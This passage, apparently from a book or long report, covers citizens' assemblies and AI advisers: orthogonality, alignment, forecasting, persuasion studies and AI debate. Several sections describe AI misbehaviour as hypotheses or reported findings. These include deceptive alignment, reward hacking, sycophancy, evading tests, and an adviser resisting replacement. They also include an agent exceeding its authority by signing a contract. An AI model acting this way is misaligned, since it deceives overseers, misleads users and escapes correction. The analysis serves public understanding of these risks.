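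Experts can shape the conclusions in the same way, especially when they help to draft them. Yet citizens don't always do what experts want. In France's climate convention of 2019–20, lawyers and other specialists helped 150 citizens write their proposals. The citizens didn't propose a carbon tax, although many economists consider it the cheapest way to cut emissions. They may have missed the tax's indirect effects across the economy, or they may have remembered the protests that a fuel tax had set off the year before and cared more than the economists did about who would pay.

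### Who turns up?

Random selection produces a random sample only if people accept the invitation, and most don't. For the United Kingdom's climate assembly in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and about 6% replied. From these replies, they picked members who together matched the population in age, education and several other respects, including how worried they were about climate change. This corrects for the differences they measured, but not for a willingness to give up several weekends to talk about policy, which may go with patience or confidence in speaking. Estlund raised the same problem about educated voters.

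At the start of America in One Room, participants and the control group gave similar answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons and were thinking clearly. The two groups also did equally well on five of seven political knowledge questions. The people who travelled to Dallas were therefore not obviously more open-minded than those who stayed at home. But both groups came from a panel of people who had agreed to answer surveys, so we can learn little from the comparison about people who refuse to answer them.

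Recruiters can also fail to follow the selection procedure. In 2018 the company that recruited members for the Irish assembly found that one of its staff had brought in seven replacement members through personal contacts. The seven joined after the assembly had finished its work on abortion.

### Do groups become more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups further in the direction they already lean. Members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they want to look like good members. In 2005 he and two colleagues gathered about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado, and put them in groups with others from their own city. After the groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberals were mostly more liberal and the conservatives more conservative.

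The opposite happened in Dallas, where the groups were mixed, heard arguments from both sides and gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. Partisans who started at 0 or 10 on the scale moved towards the other side on all 26 disputed proposals, but this figure exaggerates the effect of deliberation because they could only move one way. The comparison with the control group, which also included such people, is better evidence and supports the same conclusion.

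Sunstein's result and Fishkin's are compatible, since both suggest that what people hear during the discussion matters a great deal. Even a mixed group can share a mistake. If everyone in an assembly believes something false about foreigners, and no foreigner or well-informed speaker is there, the discussion may only make them more certain.

### From the assembly to the polling station

These bodies show that many ordinary people can follow a complicated argument and change their minds because of it, but not that they do so before an election. Most voters talk about politics with people who agree with them and have little reason to study a proposal, and the participants in Dallas drifted back toward their earlier views once they returned to those conditions. Brennan's evidence about ignorant voters and Fishkin's evidence about thoughtful ones can therefore both be accurate, even if they describe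 the same people.

Outside the courts, researchers have seldom tested whether ordinary citizens in an assembly judge better than experts given the same evidence, time and discussion. An assembly also includes some clever people. The participants in America in One Room who began knowing least about politics showed the largest lasting rise in engagement, so the well informed weren't the only ones to benefit, but this doesn't show whose arguments persuaded the rest.

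Letting far more voters deliberate could improve elections. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a national holiday for deliberation. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, examines a cheaper method, in which software moderates small groups online.

In 2010 a panel of 24 randomly selected Oregon voters spent five days studying a proposal for longer mandatory sentences for some repeat offenders. They opposed it 21 to 3, and the state printed their reasons in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. In an experiment, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the proposal than people who didn't. But many voters never read the statement, and the proposal passed with about 57% of the vote.

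## Does the suspicion of clever advisers carry over to advanced AI?

Many of Oregon's voters never read the panel's reasons, but some of them might have asked an AI adviser, meaning an AI system whose answers people or governments use to make decisions. Such an adviser may one day understand sentencing policy far better than the panel, the legislature or any criminologist, while its aims remain in doubt. Cleon's worry about gifted speakers would then apply even more strongly. According to the earlier formula, greater ability improves advice only if the adviser's aims agree with the public's more often than not.

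### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an intelligent machine need not have the good aims that Plato hoped to find in people who really loved truth. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could use this skill to count the grains of sand on an island or to make as many paperclips as possible, and greater intelligence would improve its performance without changing its goal.

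He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a machine that can rewrite itself and whose goal is to be stupid will soon make itself less clever.

The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about what is good for a town and have no wish to bring it about. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides those beliefs, or become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. There might also be objective moral facts that a machine can't grasp because it lacks some faculty that people have.

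If the thesis is true, evidence about clever people is a poor guide to clever machines. The more intelligent Swedes gave more to charity, but all of them were humans with much the same evolved feelings. Bostrom pictures human minds as a small cluster in a huge space of possible minds, and a pattern inside the cluster may not hold outside it.

The thesis shows only that a highly able AI could have bad aims, so we can't infer good aims from high ability. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reasonably objects that people treat this possibility as evidence that hostile AI is likely. How often a real adviser's aims will match the public's depends on how its developer trained it.

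### Would a wiser machine want better things?

Immanuel Kant thought that more rational beings would understand morality better and be more willing to act on it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Derek Parfit and Peter Singer closer to Kant's view, because they hope that the ability to reason about how to achieve goals might also lead to moral insight.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligent AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. Their example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the board and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise this couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing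 chess with a child may decide that the child's enjoyment matters more than the result. They think that a machine with this general intelligence could revise its goals, and that a machine without it would not escape human control, though people could still do great damage by designing or using it badly.

However, a machine can reflect on a goal without giving it up. If the program asked whether winning mattered, it would need a standard for answering, and its only standard might be winning. Bostrom adds that an agent usually has a reason to protect its current final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops having them.

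*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) replies that a machine's final goal would rarely be so definite. Even an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper. Nobody can settle all such questions beforehand, so the machine would have to work out what its goal was. Petersen thinks it would do this by making its beliefs and goals fit together. People seem to do something similar. When Scrooge comes to value good company over money, he appears to have learned something about what is worth wanting.

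Coherence may not be enough, though. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen therefore also relies on beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to have, and he begins with its need to cooperate with its own future selves. Going from that need to caring about the family on the river bank is a large step.

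*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) sets out what would have to be true for intelligence to guarantee good behaviour. There must be an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and any such agent that discovers it must act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who thought each was independently 80% likely should give all three together only a 51% chance.

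Even then, a town's adviser might not be on its side. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, an AI that knew them would disagree with people wherever people were wrong. Müller and Cannon mention, without endorsing the idea, that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them. Less dramatically, an adviser devoted to the objective good might give animals and foreigners much more weight than the residents do. It could be morally better than the residents and still have low congruence with their collective interest.

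If Kant was right, an AI's high ability is some evidence that its aims are good, but if Bostrom is right, people need separate evidence. A town that doesn't know which of them is right should look for separate evidence anyway, because checking a trustworthy adviser does much less harm than trusting an untrustworthy one.

Today's language models seem to understand what people consider right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports asking one to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which makes it less plausible that an advanced system would misunderstand its instructions so crudely. But a system with other aims would also need to know which answer people wanted to hear, and the paper acknowledges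 that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

### Aims without ambition

An AI adviser has no political career. Bostrom thinks that a concern with reputation would be natural in an evolved social species but that an artificial mind might have none. An adviser without this concern would be free of the vanity Cleon complained about, but it might still seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI whose only aim was to reduce a town's traffic would have a reason to prevent the town from replacing it with a system that had other priorities.

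Developers also can't write the aims they want directly into a system. They reward it for behaving well in training, and it may learn to pursue whatever happened to earn the reward. Petersen gives the example of a machine that is rewarded whenever its camera shows a big pile of paperclips, and learns to point the camera at photographs of them. An adviser rewarded for answers that users like might learn to please them, much as Diodotus thought that honours encouraged speakers to flatter the crowd. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) describes a more worrying possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a model seems to share its developer's aims during evaluation but pursues different ones afterwards.

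The developer has interests too. Suppose a town asks an AI adviser whether to sell land for a data centre to the firm that built the adviser. The system may have no stake in the sale, but the firm that trained it does. The firm wouldn't need to make the adviser lie, since having it leave out one good objection might be enough. The firm might also want to please a government that can regulate it. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that AI developers increasingly set rules that affect what people can say and find out, though no public has authorised them to. He quotes his earlier description of social media platforms as "too public to be fully private" and too interested in profit for people to trust them with the public interest.

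A human adviser's mistakes usually affect one town or one country, but a single AI model may advise millions of people. Suppose 1,000 towns want to know whether a new coating will stop their bridges rusting. If each asks its own engineer, and the engineers are independently right 90% of the time, about 100 towns will get the wrong answer, and the others can learn from their mistake. If every town asks the same AI, which is right 99% of the time, the average number of towns with the wrong answer falls to 10, but this average comes from a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong together. The AI is therefore better on average, but it is the worse choice if the country can't cope with replacing every bridge at once. Using several models would help only if they made different mistakes, which is less likely if their developers trained them on much the same text.

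An AI adviser's clearest advantage over a politician is that researchers can test it repeatedly. They can ask it to consider the same bridge a thousand times, with no memory of earlier attempts and a different firm's name on the contract each time, which a town can't do with a councillor. If its recommendation changes with the name, they have found a bias. If they find no biased answers in 1,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the system gives biased answers to fewer than about 3 in 1,000 questions like those. An adviser that answers ten million such questions a day could still give nearly 30,000 biased answers. The tests also reveal little about a system that can recognise them and behave differently, or about questions unlike any the researchers asked.

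### Who should choose an AI's aims?

Before developers can train a system to have the right aims, somebody has to decide what those aims are. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare "epistocratic" approaches, which base this decision on ethical theories and the views of people who count as moral experts, with democratic ones, which give it to everyone the system affects.

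They separate this decision from the technical problem of making a system follow it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a system's answers, and developers use those judgements to train it. In constitutional AI, developers train a system to follow a written list of principles. Either the public or experts could supply the judgements or the principles, although the first method sounds democratic and the second sounds like a job for experts. So a firm that pays thousands of people to rate answers has not necessarily let the public decide anything.

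One argument for asking the public is that reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether ethical questions have correct answers, so experts can't prove that their rules are the right ones. Giving everyone a say is supposed to justify the rules without such proof. Defenders of democracy can also argue that people know what is good for them, or use the jury theorem to argue that large groups judge well. Steingrüber and Baum reply that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, and that experts could hold a large vote among themselves. The jury theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, so it is hard to combine with an argument based partly on doubt that one exists.

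Steingrüber and Baum find the argument from coercion more promising. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to order meat because its rules forbid it. It has limited what you can do without claiming any authority over you. You can hardly complain of coercion if another assistant will place the order or there is a butcher nearby, just as you can hardly complain if your local supermarket is vegan. But if everybody has to shop through this one assistant, whoever wrote its rules is coercing you. Experts could therefore avoid much of the objection by making sure that people can choose among AI systems with different values. This works better for shopping than for collective decisions, because a town can build only one bridge even if every resident consults a different adviser.

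Experts may also be able to justify their rules without knowing which moral theory is true. One method, which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have defended, scores each option according to each moral view and weights the scores by how likely each view is to be correct. Suppose the assistant's designers think there is a 60% chance that eating meat is harmless and a 40% chance that it is seriously wrong. With these invented scores, the assistant should refuse:

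| Option | Score if meat is harmless (60%) | Score if meat is seriously wrong (40%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the meat | 1 | −10 | −3.4 |
| Refuse | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |

If the designers had scored the wrong as −2 instead of −10, the total for ordering the meat would be −0.2, and the assistant should order it. Nobody can measure these scores, so whoever picks them chooses ends for everybody else.

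Democratic procedures have problems too. An equal vote assumes that people's views should count equally, and someone who rejects this will not accept the vote as a justification. The points everyone can agree on may also be too few to determine how an AI should behave. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture may work best, at least for some uses. For example, the public might say which considerations matter, and experts might add any it had missed. This resembles Christiano's division between citizens and experts, and it will be just as hard to separate the two jobs.

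People may also reject a system that works well because they don't accept its owner's right to run it. Abiri points out that this has already happened with social media. He wants institutions that the public recognises to make the most important rules, give reasons people can follow, and provide a way to challenge the results. A company's own appeals board, such as Meta's Oversight Board, may lead it to use its power more fairly, but can't justify the company having that power. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean that people believe the power is rightful. This belief is important for keeping the peace, but it doesn't guarantee congruence, because people have also believed that some very bad rulers held power rightfully.

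### Checks that fail together

Rost asks what would happen if an AI had authority of its own. He imagines a system far more capable than any human institution but with only a limited mandate, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. People can suspend or abolish it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. He also assumes it at least tries to do its job.

Even under these favourable assumptions, Rost finds that the arrangement fails four of his six tests. Citizens can't assess its reasons or effectively contest its decisions, its mandate tends to grow, and too much depends on a single system. Better institutions might solve the last two problems. He thinks the first two need new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and the people they rule have similar minds.

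A central bank shows why this assumption matters. Few legislators can follow its economic models, but they can see whether prices are rising, question its governor and appoint a new one. These checks work fairly independently, so one can catch what another misses. If three checks were fully independent and each missed 20% of serious mistakes, all three would miss only 0.8%. But overseers who can't tell whether an AI has made a mistake will also fail to ask the right questions or see any reason to replace it. Like voters who all err for the same reason, the three checks may then be no better than one and miss 20% of serious mistakes.

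Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they saw it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. Its workings were hidden only because the company treated them as a trade secret. A patient reader can follow a 200-page legal judgment, even though it is hard to read. But if an AI's reasoning took steps that no human could follow, publishing it would not help, because Christiano's chain of explanation from economist to analyst to journalist to voter would have no one to start it.

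Yet people can often check an answer without understanding how somebody reached it. An engineer who could not have invented a bridge design can still test it by loading a model until it breaks. A thirty-year plan for the economy is much harder to check, so the difficulty of checking depends on the question as well as on the gap in ability.

Rost also expects any limits on the AI's mandate to weaken. A legislature that sees the system do one job well may give it another, and then a third. Each transfer could be lawful and even sensible, but together they would leave the legislature with little to decide.

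One objection is that Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so an AI that no human can match was bound to fail them. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the tests. That shows the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could ever pass. He also concedes that several AI systems checking one another might do better than one.

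### When the adviser is almost always right

Estlund's objection was that knowing best doesn't make anyone the boss. This is easier to accept about an economist who is often wrong than about an AI that almost never is. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time about whether a bridge's piers will hold, and the residents, judging independently of the AI, are right 60% of the time. They will disagree with the AI about 40% of the time, and they will be right in only 1.5% of those disagreements. If the town votes to ignore the AI's warning, the people who drive across the bridge will bear the risk, including those who voted to listen. Brennan would say the town had wronged them.

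This is a strong reason to follow the AI's advice about piers, but it doesn't give the AI a right to enforce that advice. A roofer who has never made a mistake still has no right to replace your tiles without asking. But Estlund's other reason, that people may reasonably refuse to accept that somebody is wiser than they are, becomes weaker, because anyone could check the AI's record against which bridges are still standing.

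Such a record could matter under the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The residents already have reason to keep their cars out of the river, so they could sensibly agree to be bound by the AI's verdict on the piers. Rost considers this the most promising justification for an AI's authority, but notes that people would have to judge the record for themselves. That would be hard after the AI had managed an economy for decades, because nobody could easily say what would have happened without it. The AI might also know which statistics people would judge it by, and be able to improve those without improving much else.

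The AI's record on piers also doesn't show whether shorter journeys are worth the loss of quiet on one street. An AI could have a perfect record on questions that people can check and still pursue a different aim on those they can't. The town therefore has a reason to keep the power to overrule the AI, even though using that power on questions about piers would nearly always be a mistake.

That power is hard to keep usable. The Wisconsin court said that COMPAS could inform a sentence but not determine it, which makes sense as long as judges can still form their own opinions. Residents who have been wrong in nearly every disagreement with the AI will stop disagreeing, and after a generation the town may have nobody who can tell when it should disagree. To prevent this, the town could let the AI decide about piers for five years at a time and keep employing an engineer who can calculate the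 loads without it.

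## What does the evidence show about AI advice on public questions?

People and governments already ask AI systems about public questions. Forecasts are the easiest answers to score because we can soon compare them with what happened.

### Level with the best human forecasters

In 2024, the public's typical forecast was more accurate than those of the leading AI models. A year later, the models had overtaken the public but not the superforecasters, the most accurate people in Tetlock's tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters on an updated version of ForecastBench, where lower scores are better. These correspond to typical errors of about 32 and 28 percentage points.

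By July 2026 several AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The remaining differences could easily be due to chance. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. However, the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how well they would have done on the newer ones.

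In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment disputes the comparison, though it has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It says that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss their forecasts and keep revising them. It also points out that when an earlier model, GPT-4.5, was given prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. An AI that copies market prices is useful only for questions people bet on, and few people bet on local questions such as whether a small town's bridge will exceed its budget.

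The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI systems, or bots, answer the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for a team of the best bots. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
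| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences are too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. But in September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). A single contest involves a lot of luck, so the best AI systems and the best people seem about equally good on questions whose answers become known within a few months.

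Metaculus also found that combining more bots did not improve the forecasts. The best ten combined scored −0.3 against the professionals, and all 274 combined scored −12.1. A town that wanted a forecast would therefore do better to combine a few systems with good records than to average all those available.

### From forecasts to policies

As with Tetlock's experts, a good forecasting record doesn't show that an AI knows what difference a policy would make, because forecasts can be accurate without being about a policy's effects.

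Suppose the council wants to know whether a bridge would bring more trade to the high street. The local economy is equally likely to grow or shrink. The council builds 80% of the time when the economy grows and 20% of the time when it shrinks, because it can better afford a bridge in good times. Trade rises 90% of the time in a growing economy and 30% of the time in a shrinking one, whether or not the council builds. A perfect forecaster would say that trade has a 78% chance of rising if the council builds and a 42% chance if it doesn't. Both figures are correct, but a councillor who took the gap between them as the effect of the bridge would spend millions on a bridge that brings no extra trade.

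Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Models have improved since, but in late 2026 experts at the institute still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at such questions. They would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person.

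An AI can consider far more combinations of circumstances than a person has time for. It could compare what would happen with and without the bridge in a growing economy, a shrinking one, and so on. In the example above, this would show that the bridge had no effect. But the method works only if somebody thinks of the circumstances that matter. The institute is testing models with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows, which is impossible with a real council's decisions.

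Long-term forecasts are another gap in the evidence. Modern AI is too new for anyone to have checked its 25-year forecasts, but a public project such as a bridge may last 100 years.

### More persuasive and less accurate

People may also follow an AI's advice because the AI argues well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this, covering 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told a model to argue for a position in a written conversation. They then compared participants' agreement with that position to the agreement of people who had not had such a conversation.

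Instructing the model to give people plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Training mattered more than tailoring. In one method, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the first model then sent that reply. This added 2.3 points among freely available models and made a small one about as persuasive as a much larger commercial system.

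Hackenburg and colleagues then assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made, using another AI whose ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims one version of GPT-4o made were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

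The study also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive methods. A conversation would then contain about 22 factual claims, 30% of them inaccurate, or roughly six or seven false claims. In the average condition, a conversation contained about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or roughly one false claim.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many supporting facts soon runs short of true ones. If so, a developer might be able to train a model to be both persuasive and accurate, but one who rewards only persuasion has no reason to expect accuracy.

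### Against debaters and canvassers

Politicians and campaigners have always tried to persuade people, so it matters whether AI does it better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint, compared AI with several groups of people who argued for the same positions on British policy:

| Who did the persuading | Average change in opinion, in points |
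|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a program that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

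The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. A debater typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests it had been winning by saying more, rather than by finding arguments the world champions hadn't thought of.

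Participants could hardly tell which claims were true. Their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. This decline makes a single conversation less alarming, although a campaign could hold its conversations in the last week before a vote.

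The format also favored the AI. Canvassers usually meet people face to face, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second, and the participants were paid to stay and talk. Still, in a further experiment where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. Professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, even though their firm had raised money for that charity for years.

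### Why persuasion is not evidence of good advice

In all these experiments, the AI argued for positions that other people had chosen. The issues in the *Science* study were politically balanced, so models moved people to the left on some questions and to the right on others. Their success is therefore no evidence of which positions were right.

People follow a persuasive adviser more often, but whether this helps them depends on the adviser's ability and congruence. Suppose the residents would choose the better of two bridges 60% of the time on their own. An adviser who recommends the better bridge 90% of the time raises this to 66% if they follow him in a fifth of cases, and to 78% if they follow him in three fifths. The able adviser with conflicting aims in the earlier example was right only 41% of the time, so following him in a fifth of cases lowers their accuracy to 56%, and following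 him in three fifths lowers it to 49%.

These figures assume that people are equally likely to follow good and bad advice. A public that could spot bad arguments would be safer, but participants could not recognise false claims, which suggests that this protection is weak when an AI produces dozens of such claims in a few minutes. A resident would learn more about an AI adviser from its record than from how convincing she found it.

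Persuasive AI might also give more power to the firms that supply it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign can use the best system, its developer may decide which positions it will argue for. More hopefully, they suggest that small charities and local groups could afford advocacy that only rich organisations can buy now. The families on the river bank could then respond to the contractor, provided the developer allows its system to be used to argue their case.

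### Telling people what they want to hear

Developers use the word sycophancy for an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and rated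 its answers higher. Users' approval is therefore a poor guide to the quality of advice, and training a model on that approval can make its advice worse.

These were private quarrels, but an AI that agrees with each user would also do harm in public ones. Like Maskin and Tirole's pandering politician, it adds nothing to what people already think. If a resident is right about the bridge 60% of the time, an AI that repeats her opinion will also be right 60% of the time, but she may now feel as sure as if she had asked an engineer. The AI has also told the contractor that he is right, so both arrive at the town meeting less willing to compromise.

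### Political slant

An AI may instead push everyone in the same direction. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers asked the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

Perceived slant doesn't always mean error, because if the facts about a policy favour one party, an accurate answer will look biased to the other. A model could then win approval from both sides by leaving those facts out. But citizens can't correct for a bias they don't know about, and people of every political opinion get advice from these models.

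There is some evidence that an AI model's political slant affects its users' decisions. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had Americans consult a liberal, conservative or neutral model. One task was to act as a mayor and divide money between public services. People tended to move towards the model's politics, even when these were the opposite of their own. The researchers had slanted the models deliberately, so ordinary models may have less influence.

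Accuracy is easier to judge when a voter asks only what a party's position is, because the party has usually published it. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models official statements of party positions from the German and Dutch elections of 2025, then altered the statements to see how the models would cope. They scored each answer on whether it represented the statement faithfully, avoided taking sides, and expressed the right amount of certainty. The German results, averaged over the models, were:

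| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| A clear statement | 97% |
| No relevant statement | 86% |
| A vague statement | 85% |
| Two contradictory statements | 80% |

Surrounding the clear statement with irrelevant ones made almost no difference. The models did worst when the correct answer was that the evidence was missing or unclear. They also toned down strong political language, which could make an extreme party sound more moderate than it is. Their failures varied with the party's name and the language of the answer, which suggests that the models relied partly on what they had already learned about the parties.

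Peters and colleagues used other AI models to score the answers, so the scores may include those models' mistakes. Even so, the results suggest that voters can reasonably ask an AI to explain a clear manifesto, but should read the original when the party has been vague, as parties often are on the hardest questions.

### AI that acts for people

An AI that acts for people, instead of only answering them, must also stay within the authority they have given it. Suppose a developer finds in its own tests that a new model is more capable than the last one but doesn't reliably stay within that authority. For example, if it were asked only to collect quotes from contractors for a bridge, it might sign a contract with one of them to get the bridge built sooner.

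This fault wouldn't show that the model gave bad advice about bridges, and if the developer held the model back, its tests would have protected the public. But the developer is judging its own product, so a town that wanted an AI to negotiate with contractors would have reason to ask someone else to repeat the tests.

### Helping groups find common ground

AI can also help people reach their own decision. In a 2024 experiment, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that drafted statements for small groups that disagreed about British political questions. Each member first wrote an opinion. The system produced several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the best combined ranking. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

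Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements reflected the majority's view but also included the minority's criticisms. The AI's advantage over human mediators was modest, but a town could use such a system with thousands of residents at once, which no mediator could manage. A statement everyone accepts can still be wrong, because the system searched for agreement without checking whether the opinions were true.

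Bakker also worked on a more recent system, intended to make decisions acceptable to the people who lose. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on the minimum wage and hiring policies. The system placed everyone on a chart according to how strongly it expected them to support a proposal. Participants could click on other people to hear recordings of them describing the experiences behind their views.

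In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored the chart found the decisions more legitimate and the other participants more rational, even though everyone encountered some decisions they opposed. Exploring the chart did not consistently make them more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them, perhaps because it also showed how far apart their views were.

A resident who hears why a nurse wants the bridge may learn something about the collective interest. But a council could use the same technique to make residents feel better about a bridge in the wrong place.

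### Two advisers who disagree

AI researchers have tested a version of Machiavelli's idea that people judge well after hearing two equally able opponents. They call it debate, and they hope it will let a less able judge supervise more able systems. Debate should work if exposing a bad argument is easier than defending one.

In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the models could quote but the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. They also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The experiments on political persuasion might suggest the opposite, but in those the AI had no opponent to point out its false claims.

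Those questions had answers in the text, and few people care much about the plot of an unfamiliar story. Salman Rahman and colleagues chose a harder subject for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asking people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Judges who heard two opposed AI advisers were 10% more accurate overall than those who heard one. The improvement was about 15% for people with mainstream views on the pandemic, but only 5% for sceptics, who most needed correcting.

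The results are encouraging for questions about means, such as whether a bridge design will carry the traffic, though debate may still fail when both advisers make the same mistake or neither mentions a problem. For questions about ends, two advisers can make sure the residents hear the case for quiet as well as for speed, but the adviser who debates better isn't necessarily defending the best trade-off.

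### What governments use it for

Governments mostly use AI to handle documents. In a 2025 review of the English and Welsh water industry, British officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 public responses by theme. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, reports the government's claim that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses it to classify legislative material.

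People still make the decision after AI sorts the responses, but the sorting affects what they know. The experts can't have read all 50,000 responses carefully in twenty-two hours, which allows about 1.6 seconds for each. Checking a sample would show whether the main themes were right, but it could easily miss the one letter from a family whose house floods, which may matter more to the decision than a thousand letters repeating the same complaint. People can also use AI to submit large numbers of invented or copied objections, and then the most common theme may reflect only who had the best software.

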